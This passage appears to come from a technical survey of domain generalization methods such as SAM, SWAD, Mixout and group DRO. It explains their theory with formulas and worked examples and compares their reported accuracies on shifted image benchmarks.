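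But a large gradient only shows that the network's prediction is sensitive to a feature, not whether that feature is spurious. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds already recognises the birds by their shape. The cells with the largest gradients then cover the bird, and muting them leaves a picture of water labelled "waterbird". Since most waterbirds in the training set are on water, the next update strengthens the link between water and the label, which we want the network to ignore. If the network had relied on the water instead, the same procedure would have pushed it towards using the bird.

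RSC can also mute all the useful features. If a tumour occupies a small part of a tissue image and RSC mutes that part, the network has to predict "cancer" from healthy tissue, which it can only do by memorising the image or using an incidental clue, such as the hospital's stain. RSC therefore suits tasks with several reliable features better than tasks that depend on a single one.

The theory doesn't resolve this. Huang and colleagues hold the features fixed and analyse only the layers above them. They assume that a single classifier is optimal in every domain, and that domains differ only in incidental features, such as whether a cat is sitting by a window. One result shows that the gap between the losses with and without the muted features shrinks at each step, provided that muting raises the loss and the learning rate is small. The network therefore comes to depend less on whatever RSC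 mutes, whether or not that helps. Another result is a generalization bound, but the published inequality contains the trained classifier's loss on the training distribution rather than on the new one.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A trained network sits at a point in the space of all possible parameters. The loss around that point may rise steeply, in which case the minimum is sharp, or slowly, in which case it is flat. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low training loss:

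$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss and $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Foret and colleagues also add weight decay. Group DRO takes the worst case over mixtures of groups, whereas SAM takes it over small changes to the parameters and keeps the data fixed.

Finding the exact maximum would be expensive, so SAM approximates it. Let $g=\nabla L(\theta)$. For a small change $\epsilon$,

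$$L(\theta+\epsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\epsilon^\top g$$

Among all changes of length at most $\rho$, the one that raises this expression most points along the gradient:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Substituting it gives $\hat\epsilon^\top g=\rho\lVert g\rVert^2/\lVert g\rVert=\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)\ \approx\ L(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert$$

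To first order, then, SAM adds $\rho$ times the gradient norm to the loss. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch.
2. Step uphill to $\theta+\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ at this new point.
4. Return to $\theta$ and step downhill with $g'$, so that $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta g'$.

We can check that this reduces the penalised loss. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, then

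$$g'\approx g+H\hat\epsilon=g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The last term is $\rho$ times the gradient of $\lVert g\rVert$, so $g'$ approximates the gradient of $L+\rho\lVert\nabla L\rVert$ without the need to compute $H$. Foret and colleagues drop a further term of order $\rho^2$, which arises because $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $\theta$. Including it made results worse in an initial experiment.

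For the one-parameter loss $L=\frac{a}{2}\theta^2$ with $\rho=0.05$, the added penalty at $\theta=0.1$ is 0.005 in a flat valley with $a=1$ and 0.5 in a sharp one with $a=100$. At the bottom of either valley, the gradient is zero and so is the first-order penalty, but the true worst-case loss is $a\rho^2/2$, which is 0.00125 in the flat valley and 0.125 in the sharp one. The gradient penalty therefore favours flat regions while the gradient is nonzero, but can't by itself distinguish a flat minimum from a sharp one.

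SAM needs two gradient computations per step, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many passes to keep the comparison fair. With a wide residual network and strong data augmentation, SAM lowered the test error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. These are large gains for heavily tuned networks, but the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and the theorem that motivates SAM covers only that case.

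### Averaging weights along the way

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, applied the idea of flat minima to domain generalization. Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), leaves the loss unchanged. It trains with ERM and averages the parameters over a stretch of training:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

The result is a single network, so prediction takes no more computation than usual. Averaging starts at $t_s$, when the loss on validation data from the training domains stops falling. It ends at $t_e$, when that loss has stayed more than 30% above its value at $t_s$ (20% on VLCS). SWAD collects a set of parameters at every step, whereas an earlier method, stochastic weight averaging, collects only a few sets at fixed intervals. Collecting at every step helps because networks overfit small datasets such as PACS within a few passes.

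Averaging parameters can find the middle of a valley in the loss. For example, if the loss is $\theta^2$ and training bounces between $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$, every step has a loss of 1, but the average of the parameters has a loss of 0. On PACS, Cha and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through several points of a training run. ERM's solutions lay near the edge of a flat region, and the averaged solutions lay near its centre.

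The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on unseen domains. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four visual styles, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals from four camera locations.

| Dataset | ERM, DomainBed's figures | ERM, rerun by Cha and colleagues | SAM | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
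| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD beats ERM by 3.6 points, but they compare it with DomainBed's ERM figures. They trained three times as long on DomainNet, which raised ERM by 3.1 points there. Against their own rerun of ERM, SWAD's average gain is 2.7 points and SAM's is only 0.3. SWAD still beat the rerun on all five datasets, which is decent evidence that averaging weights helps.

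SWAD also helped without separate training domains. It raised accuracy from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and from 76.5% to 77.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

SAM did better in later tests. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) finds that it generalizes much better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent on out-of-distribution data. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also reports gains over the optimiser Adam under distribution shift. The gains are smaller in gradual domain adaptation, where a network adapts in steps through domains that lie between the training and test domains. There SAM beat Adam by an average of 0.82% across four benchmarks, and its strongest variants beat Adam by 1.52%.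 SAM may well help under some shifts, but in the comparison by Cha and colleagues its benefit on new domains was smaller and less consistent than SWAD's.

### Is flatness the reason?

Cha and colleagues argue that a flat minimum should suffer less when the loss surface moves between training and test domains. Their first theorem bounds the expected loss on a new domain $T$, given $I$ training domains $D_i$ and a loss between 0 and 1. With high probability,

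$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\ <\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta+\Delta)\ +\ \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)\ +\ \text{a confidence term}$$

The maximum is the highest training loss within distance $\gamma$ of the parameters, much as in SAM, and a flat minimum keeps it small. The divergence measures the distance between domains:

$$\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)=2\sup_A\big|P_{D_i}(A)-P_T(A)\big|$$

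The divergence term compares how often images of any kind $A$ occur in the two domains. If no kind of image differs in frequency by more than 5 percentage points, the term adds at most 0.05 to the bound. But if some test can perfectly separate the new domain from each training domain, the term is 1, the highest possible loss. Pencil sketches are easy to separate from photographs, so the bound is almost uninformative for PACS.

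Training can't reduce this term, because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The theorem also assumes that one labelling function holds in every domain, which rules out concept shift. Cha and colleagues note that dropping this assumption would add another term.

The confidence term is a problem even without a distribution shift. It contains the logarithm of $(\text{diameter}/\gamma)^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, about 23 million in a ResNet-50, and the diameter is that of the parameter space. If the diameter is only ten times $\gamma$, the term exceeds 70 for a dataset the size of PACS. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the term grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches zero, and attribute this to a loose proof technique.

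*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) connects sharpness to a model's tolerance of changes in the data, and derives a tighter bound on out-of-distribution error than bounds that ignore this tolerance. This strengthens the case for a link between flatness and generalization, but a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that the link can fail even without a distribution shift. In convex problems, a sharpness-aware form of gradient descent can reach a flat minimum that generalizes worse than the solution found by ordinary gradient descent, and SAM itself can converge to a minimum that isn't flat.

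The experiments on PACS fit the flatness account fairly well. Cha and colleagues measured how much the loss rose at random points around each solution. SWAD was flattest, followed by stochastic weight averaging, SAM and ERM, and their accuracies ranked in the same order. But averaging parameters can also act like averaging the predictions of several networks, which would help for a reason other than flatness. Combining SAM with SWAD averaged 65.5%, below SWAD alone at 66.9%, though we might expect the two to work well together if only flatness mattered. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the averaged networks less diverse, which fits the ensemble explanation better than the flatness one.

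### Sharpness depends on how weights are scaled

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) raises a more basic objection, that reparameterising a network can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one without changing any prediction.

Suppose a network has two parameters, $f(x)=a\,\max(0,bx)$, and one training example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. For positive $b$, the squared loss is $(ab-1)^2$, so every pair with $ab=1$ fits the example perfectly. The largest curvature at such a minimum is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 when $a=b=1$ and about 200 when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. The second minimum is about 50 times as sharp, but both networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same error on every domain.

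This refutes the claim that sharpness alone determines error on new data. SAM and SWAD may still be useful, because ordinary training may never reach such lopsided solutions. SAM's weight decay, for example, favours $a=b=1$.

One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which scales each change to the size of the parameter it affects. If $a$ and $b$ can each change by at most 5%, the two minima above become equally sharp. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions on networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models. Sharpness correlated poorly with generalization and better with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima had lower out-of-distribution error. These results are the most direct evidence against using flatness to predict performance under shift, but they are correlations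 across trained models and don't show the effect of reducing sharpness during training.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure flatness. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that some measures stay the same when whole layers are rescaled but not when single neurons are. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) builds on measures that use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much a network's output probabilities change when its parameters do. It suggests that flatness-aware training would be more robust with this geometry than with the Euclidean distance SAM ordinarily uses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) explores using the spectral norm to measure SAM's uphill step.

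### Where gradient matching begins

Fish, Fishr and AND-mask also use gradients, but they make gradients agree across domains and therefore impose explicit invariance. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the loss gradient is $(3,1)$ on photographs and $(-1,1)$ on cartoons. ERM follows the average, $(1,1)$. The methods that match gradients treat the conflict in the first parameter as a warning:

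- Fish encourages a larger inner product between the domains' gradients. Here it is $3\times(-1)+1\times1=-2$, a sign of conflict.
- AND-mask updates only parameters whose gradients have the same sign in enough domains. If it requires full agreement, it changes the gradient to $(0,1)$.
- Fishr penalises differences between domains in how much the gradients of single examples vary.

SAM would step uphill along the pooled gradient, $(1,1)$, without comparing photographs with cartoons. Shuffling the domain labels would change what Fish, Fishr and AND-mask do but would not affect SAM or RSC. SWAD uses the labels only to balance each batch across domains.

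In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) treat Fish as a penalty method, like CORAL. They argue that such penalties can narrow the gap between seen and unseen domains while raising the loss on both. Their method minimises the penalty only as far as it can without compromising the training loss. It also limits how much information the updates carry about the domain, so it belongs among the explicit invariance methods too.

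Sharpness-aware gradient matching (SAGM) aligns the gradient of the ordinary loss with that of SAM's perturbed loss. Despite its name, it doesn't compare domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM. SAGM's standard error is 1.2 points, so these figures don't show whether flatness or gradient agreement works better. *DGSAM* (2025) brings SAM closer to explicit invariance methods by targeting the sharpness of individual domains, which requires domain labels.

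### Mixout and recent work on averaging

Most image networks in these experiments start from pretrained parameters, and fine-tuning can destroy useful features they already had. Mixout limits this damage by randomly replacing a share $s$ of the current parameters $\theta$ with their pretrained values $\theta_0$ at each training step, then updating only the rest. It makes a new random selection at each step, so every parameter gets some training.

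Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, found that domain generalization requires swapping a surprisingly high share of the parameters, 80% for a ResNet-50 and 90% for a small vision transformer. In the ResNet they swap whole convolutional filters, which scored 1.6 points higher than swapping single parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unseen domains. The ensemble averages the predictions of 18 separately trained networks.

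| Dataset | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, Mixout | ResNet-50, ensemble | Transformer, ERM | Transformer, Mixout | Transformer, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.66 | 87.94 | 89.05 | 86.04 | 86.79 | 87.89 |
| VLCS | 79.64 | 79.40 | 80.03 | 79.83 | 79.27 | 80.96 |
| OfficeHome | 70.46 | 72.14 | 71.77 | 71.14 | 72.58 | 72.99 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.62 | 58.42 | 54.10 | 42.30 | 45.51 | 43.86 |
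| DomainNet | 48.48 | 47.69 | 49.11 | 47.49 | 47.45 | 49.24 |
| Average | 67.77 | 69.12 | 68.80 | 65.36 | 66.32 | 67.00 |

Mixout is competitive with the ensemble but uses a small fraction of the training compute. It also uses about 30% less compute than ERM, because the network needs no gradients for the swapped parameters. But most of its average gain comes from TerraIncognita. Without that dataset, the ResNet-50's average gain over ERM falls from 1.35 points to 0.23.

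The ERM baseline reported alongside Mixout averages 67.77%, higher than the 66.9% that SWAD reached in 2021 with the same architecture on the same five datasets. Differences in setup between papers can outweigh the gain from a method, so only comparisons within a paper are informative.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues explain Mixout as a cheap ensemble. Each random selection defines a different network, and the expected parameters are $\bar\theta=\theta_0+(1-s)(\theta-\theta_0)$. Expanding the output around $\bar\theta$ gives

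$$f(\theta_{\text{mix}})\approx f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f(\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_{\text{mix}}-\bar\theta)$$

The last term averages to zero, so one network with the expected parameters approximates the average prediction of all the mixtures. The approximation holds when fine-tuning keeps $\theta$ close to $\theta_0$.

But the ensemble explanation is incomplete, because on an unseen domain of OfficeHome the single network was about one point more accurate than an average over 100 sampled mixtures, which should have been the better ensemble. Closeness to the pretrained parameters can't be the whole explanation either, because an ordinary penalty on the distance from them raised ERM's accuracy on OfficeHome by less than 0.2 points with either network.

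Weight averaging still helps ERM in these newer experiments. On OfficeHome, averaging weights during training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.46% to 71.61% and the transformer's from 71.14% to 71.90%. Adding it to Mixout raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5 points but slightly lowered the transformer's.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) also tested a sparse version of SWAD on OfficeHome, with one saved network for every 100 training steps. This version had higher accuracy on unseen domains and better calibration than two rules for picking a single saved network. However, the averaged network also needed new normalisation statistics, computed from 500 batches of training-domain data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

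## What is guaranteed, and for which test data

The theorems behind these methods concern different quantities, and only some involve test data. The table gives the main result for four methods.

| Method | Proved result | Quantity | Main premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | No mixture of the groups gives a higher loss than the worst group | Expected test loss | Every test example belongs to a known group, and the distribution within each group stays the same |
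| SWAD | The loss on a new domain is below the highest training loss near the parameters plus two further terms | Expected test loss | One labelling function holds in every domain |
| Mixup | The training loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus terms in the logit's slope and curvature | Training loss | The loss and the network are smooth, and higher-order terms are small |
| Spectral decoupling | Training ends with the same margin on every training example | Training logits | The network is linearised and flexible enough to set each logit independently |

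The SWAD bound includes the distance between domains, so it is almost useless for domains as different as photographs and sketches. The group DRO bound has no distance term, and it holds for any model, including one trained with ERM. To use it, we measure the model's error on fresh examples from each group and take the highest. With 100 fresh examples from a group and a true error of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the result is imprecise for small groups.

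The results for Mixup and SD don't involve a test distribution, so they imply nothing about a new domain without a further assumption. For Mixup, the assumption is that the new inputs lie near the lines between training examples and that the true labels change along those lines as the mixed labels do. For SD, the assumption is that the weaker features remain reliable at test time.

### Two rules that fit the training data equally well

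Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled 1, or a green circle, labelled 0, so shape and colour both predict the label perfectly. The test images are green squares and red circles. The test labels might still follow shape, which would make a green square a 1, or they might follow colour, which would make it a 0.

Let $s$ be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. On every test image, the shape rule gives $s$ and the colour rule gives $1-s$. A model $f$ has to output 0 or 1, so it agrees with exactly one of the two rules on each image. If both worlds contain the same test images, then

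$$P\big(f(x)=s\big)+P\big(f(x)=1-s\big)=1$$

The first term is the model's accuracy in the shape world and the second is its accuracy in the colour world. A model that scores 90% in one world must score 10% in the other, and no model can score above 50% in both.

More data, a larger network or a better training method can't change this, because the training data are the same in both worlds. Validation on held-out training images doesn't help either, since both rules classify all of them correctly. The limit applies only to images where the rules conflict. If they conflict on 20% of the test images, a model can be correct on the other 80% in both worlds, so its two accuracies can sum to 180%. With more than two classes, a model can also be wrong in both worlds, so its two accuracies on the conflicting images sum to at most 100%.

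A second training domain can break the tie if it contains, for example, green squares labelled 1, because only the colour rule then makes mistakes in training. A second domain with darker red squares and green circles would leave the tie in place. Even when the tie is broken, we still have to assume that a rule that holds in every training domain also holds at test time. A second domain also isn't always enough for ERM, which still follows colour on Colored MNIST.

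Group labels can show which attribute to distrust, but group DRO also needs examples of every group. If the training data contains no green squares, group DRO cannot reweight them. A few correctly labelled green squares and red circles would show whether the label follows colour or shape, assuming the same labels apply to those groups at test time.

The last option is to favour certain features. Converting every image to greyscale gives 100% accuracy in the shape world and 0% in the colour world. Training methods also favour some features without anyone having chosen them. ERM tends to use whichever feature lowers the loss fastest, and representation self-challenging pushes a network towards features it has relied on less. Each preference helps in one world and hurts in the other. With cows and camels, people can justify favouring the animal over the landscape because they know what the label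 means, but this knowledge doesn't come from the training images.

### Beyond mixtures of the training groups

Group DRO's bound stops at mixtures because it relies on the test loss being a weighted average of the group losses. A test image from outside the groups has a loss that doesn't appear in the average. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test data comes from outside, the error rate is at most

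$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\max_g \mathrm{err}_g+\varepsilon$$

If the worst-group error is 6% and 10% of the test data comes from outside the training groups, the bound on test error is 15.4%. For an entirely new domain, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is 100%.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, describe mixtures of the training domains as interpolation. For extrapolation they use a definition from the work that introduced risk extrapolation, in which the weights still sum to 1 but each can be as low as $-\alpha$. With $E$ domains, the worst case puts $-\alpha$ on every domain except the one with the highest loss, which gives

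$$(1+E\alpha)\,\max_e R_e-\alpha\sum_e R_e$$

With two domains and $\alpha=0.5$, a model with losses of 0.4 and 0.1 has a worst-case extrapolated loss of $1.5\times0.4-0.5\times0.1=0.55$. A model with a loss of 0.42 on both domains has a worst-case extrapolated loss of 0.42. The first model is better under group DRO, but the second is better under the extrapolation objective because its losses are equal.

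This kind of extrapolation is still narrow. If no training domain contains pencil sketches, every weighted sum of the training distributions gives sketches zero probability, even when some weights are negative. Some sums with negative weights are not valid distributions, because they give certain inputs negative probabilities.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then study a game with many rounds. In each round, a learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses a combination of the known domains, and the learner pays the expected loss. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

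$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta)$$

For interpolation, ERM on all the domains seen so far has regret of order $\log T$, so its average regret per round approaches zero. No other method can guarantee slower growth unless one model is optimal for every domain.

Extrapolation is computationally much harder. Subtracting a multiple of one convex loss from another can destroy convexity. For example, $1.5\theta^2-0.5(\theta^4+\theta^2)=\theta^2-0.5\theta^4$, which rises from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=1$ and then falls without limit. If the adversary can respond to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero. If the adversary must fix its choices in advance, achieving this is NP-hard. Given an oracle that solves the non-convex optimisation problems, a noisy version of ERM achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$,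 the best possible rate.

ERM is therefore optimal only in a limited sense. The theorems require strongly convex losses for the individual domains, which excludes neural networks. They also assume that the learner sees each test domain after predicting on it and can retrain, but a deployed model may get no such feedback. Low regret doesn't guarantee low loss, because even the best single model may be poor. Group DRO addresses a different problem, in which the learner has only one round and the goal is to minimise loss on the worst mixture.

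A guarantee for a new domain needs an assumption about that domain. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues assume that the classes have the same proportions in every domain. They prove that a network with zero error on the training domains also has zero error on the test domains if, within each class, its features have the same distribution in every training and test domain. The classifier then receives the same features as it did in training. Checking this condition requires labelled test data. In their experiments on Colored MNIST, most algorithms made features invariant only across the training domains. On Camelyon17, making features more invariant across all the domains coincided with worse features for the unseen ones.

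### Groups that nobody labelled

Test data can also contain groups that exist in training but have no labels. If such a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of a known group $g$, then $R_g$ is at least $s$ times the subgroup's loss, so

$$R_{\text{sub}}\le\frac{R_g}{s}$$

If the error on the known group is 6%, the error on a subgroup that makes up a tenth of it can be as high as 60%. If the subgroup makes up less than 6% of the group, its error can be 100%.

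*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that group DRO can do worse than ERM on an omitted group. ERM minimises a weighted average of all group losses, so any model with different group losses must be worse than ERM on at least one group. Otherwise, its average would be lower. The paper shows that, for at least one choice of omitted group, either ERM's model is also optimal under group DRO on the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for them has a higher loss than ERM's model on the omitted group. This doesn't show that omitting a particular group does harm, or how large any harm would be.

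The paper uses synthetic data to illustrate the problem, with two spurious features that work in opposite directions for the known groups and the omitted one. With one to three known groups, group DRO's accuracy on the omitted group was 14 to 40 points below ERM's. This is close to a worst case, because group DRO gave the omitted examples no weight, while ERM trained on them. In practice, unlabelled subgroups usually lie inside known groups and still get some weight.

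The results on real data are better for group DRO. In the paper's experiments on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, either race or gender was known during training, and the test groups combined the two. Worst-group accuracy was 41.7% for ERM and about 70% for group DRO with either attribute. However, retraining the classifier on balanced classes reached about 71% without group labels in training, so class balancing may account for much of the gain. On CivilComments, with one identity known at a time, group DRO scored 62.9% to 66.7% and ERM scored 48.0%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 63.2% for ERM on this dataset, which would remove most of the gain.

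The paper's method, MARLA, doesn't train on group labels. It corrects a trained network's logits along the feature directions where the network's errors concentrate. It had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine settings with partly known groups, but it too can correct only failures that appear in the data used for the correction.

### Guarding against every reweighting

If we don't know which groups matter, we can try to protect against every reweighting of the training data within some divergence. This often gives the same classifier as ERM, as the section on worst-group training explained. We can see why by looking at a single input.

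Suppose 70% of the examples with a certain input belong to class 1 and 30% to class 2. The best classifier for the training distribution predicts class 1, and so does a robust classifier. The robust classifier would predict class 2 only if the worst-case weights made class 2 the majority, but predicting class 2 would give the class 1 examples a higher loss and therefore more weight. This assumes that the classifier can make a separate prediction for every input and that the loss is symmetric between the classes.

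The argument does not apply to group weights, because they depend on each group's average loss over many inputs. If the groups are the classes, and the weights are 0.5 for class 1 and 2 for class 2, the shares at this input become proportional to 0.35 and 0.60, so the robust classifier predicts class 2.

Hu and colleagues compared the approaches using linear classifiers. One method protected against all reweightings within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5, and another only against reweightings of known groups within that limit. The table gives the test error in per cent for four of their twelve comparisons. The last three columns use the worst group proportions within the limit. In the MNIST task, which merges the digits into two classes, the groups are the original digits.

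| Dataset and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | All reweightings | Group reweightings | Worst-case error: ERM | All reweightings | Group reweightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, digits | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

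Protecting against group reweightings lowered the worst-case error in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though it usually raised ordinary error. Protecting against all reweightings lowered the worst-case error in only two. The test favours the group method because it measures the kind of shift that method trains for, but it still shows that a smaller uncertainty set can give more useful protection.

Hu and colleagues also show what a limit on the reweighting means. With the Pearson divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and a small enough limit $\delta$, the worst-case error is

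$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error and $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training data. Suppose a model has an error of 2% on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 42% on the other group. Its ordinary error is 4%, and with $\delta=0.5$ its worst-case error is about 10%. In that worst case, the rare group's share rises from 5% to about 20%. Ordinary group DRO would let it rise to 100%, where the error is 42%. A limit like this may be sensible if we expect the proportions to change only moderately.

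Neither approach covers new kinds of input. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) notes that $f$-divergences compare only distributions on the same support, so the resulting classifier is robust only to reweighting the training data. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball can include slightly altered images that never occurred in training. If we measure distance between pixels, the ball would have to be very large to include a pencil sketch of an object that appeared only in photographs during training.

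### When some labels are wrong

Robust objectives give more weight to examples with high loss, some of which may be mislabelled. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, study how such errors affect whether a network relies on a useful feature or a shortcut. They analyse a linear classifier with more parameters than examples. Without label errors, the useful features would predict every label correctly, and the shortcut would predict a share $\gamma$ of them. They then flip each label with probability $\eta$.

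A classifier that uses the useful features has to memorise only the flipped labels, about $\eta n$ of the $n$ examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise every example on which the shortcut disagrees with the noisy label. The difference is

$$n\big[\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\big]-n\eta=n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.95$, the shortcut requires 50 more memorised examples when there is no noise, but only 25 more when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Memorising an example makes the parameters larger, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest parameter norm. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the shortcut solution has the smaller norm if

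$$\lVert w_{\text{useful}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

Here $w_{\text{useful}}$ and $w_{\text{shortcut}}$ are the weights each solution places on its own features, and $C$ is the average penalty for memorising one example. Noise makes the condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder. When $\gamma$ reaches 1, the right-hand side is zero, which is the case where shape and colour tie. Training then selects the solution with the smaller norm, which is often the one that uses a shortcut such as colour.

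This theorem explains how ERM fails without showing that group DRO succeeds. The part of the theory about noise robustness mainly favours IRM and risk extrapolation. IRM's penalty, for instance, reverses the gradient on very confident predictions, which makes it hard to memorise a wrong label. ERM, Mixup and group DRO lack such a penalty. Qiao and Low expect group DRO to slow memorisation only temporarily, because it concentrates on the worst group.

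The results on Colored MNIST fit this prediction. After 5,000 training steps with noisy labels, group DRO was clearly ahead of ERM and slightly behind IRM and risk extrapolation. Mixup did about as badly as ERM. In a run of 20,000 steps with a quarter of the labels flipped, group DRO also memorised the noise.

The advantage didn't appear on real data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after flipping 10% of the training labels. In the first and third rows, the methods used two training domains with different shares of the minority groups. In the other two rows, they used the four true groups.

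| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two domains | 64.6 | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Waterbirds, four groups | 61.4 | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| CelebA, two domains | 65.4 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| CelebA, four groups | 63.1 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

Group DRO beat ERM by at most a point on Waterbirds and trailed it on CelebA, but it beat Mixup in three of the four rows. On datasets with unseen domains, Qiao and Low report that Mixup consistently did best and ERM was a close second, roughly the opposite of the result on Colored MNIST. With 10% noise on OfficeHome, Mixup scored 63.9%, ERM 62.2% and group DRO 61.3%.

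They suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and that real shortcuts may not be easier to learn than the useful features. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour. The comparison also has limits. ERM weighted the domains or groups equally, which made it stronger than plain ERM. Group DRO's results without added noise were well below those in the original paper, which suggests the hyperparameter search missed its best settings.

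### When the relation between input and label changes

Labels can depend on the domain, unlike random label errors, which are the same everywhere. Two people may disagree about whether the same comment is offensive, and US states have different rules on who can receive food stamps. Two papers from 2025 show why ERM can be hard to outperform in such cases and still be far from good enough.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, treat training and test domains as random draws from one population of domains. If a model takes only the input, its expected error across domains equals its error on the pooled population. The best such model therefore predicts the most common label for each input across the population, which is also the target of ERM on pooled data. Mixup, group DRO, SD and SWAD also produce models that take only the input, so with unlimited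 data and a flexible enough model, none of them can have a lower average error than ERM.

This is a strong argument for ERM, but it concerns the average over domains, not the worst one. A limited number of training domains can also misrepresent the population of domains, in which case another method may do better.

The argument against pooling is that extra information about the domain can help much more than a better training method. Suppose 90% of younger readers and 20% of older readers call a certain comment positive, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, 55% of readers call it positive, so the best pooled model predicts "positive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A model that knows the reader's age group predicts "positive" for younger readers and "negative" for older ones, and is wrong only 15% of the time.

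Zhu and colleagues prove bounds on this gain. The upper bound is the probability that the two ideal models disagree, which is 50% here. The lower bound is the average margin, where the margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels if the models disagree, and zero if they agree. Here the models disagree about older readers, with a margin of $0.8-0.2=0.6$, so the lower bound is $0.5\times0.6=30\%$, which equals the gain in the example. If the same classifier is best in every domain, the gain is zero. Zhu and colleagues think this condition roughly holds for the standard image benchmarks, which would explain why pooled ERM does so well on them.

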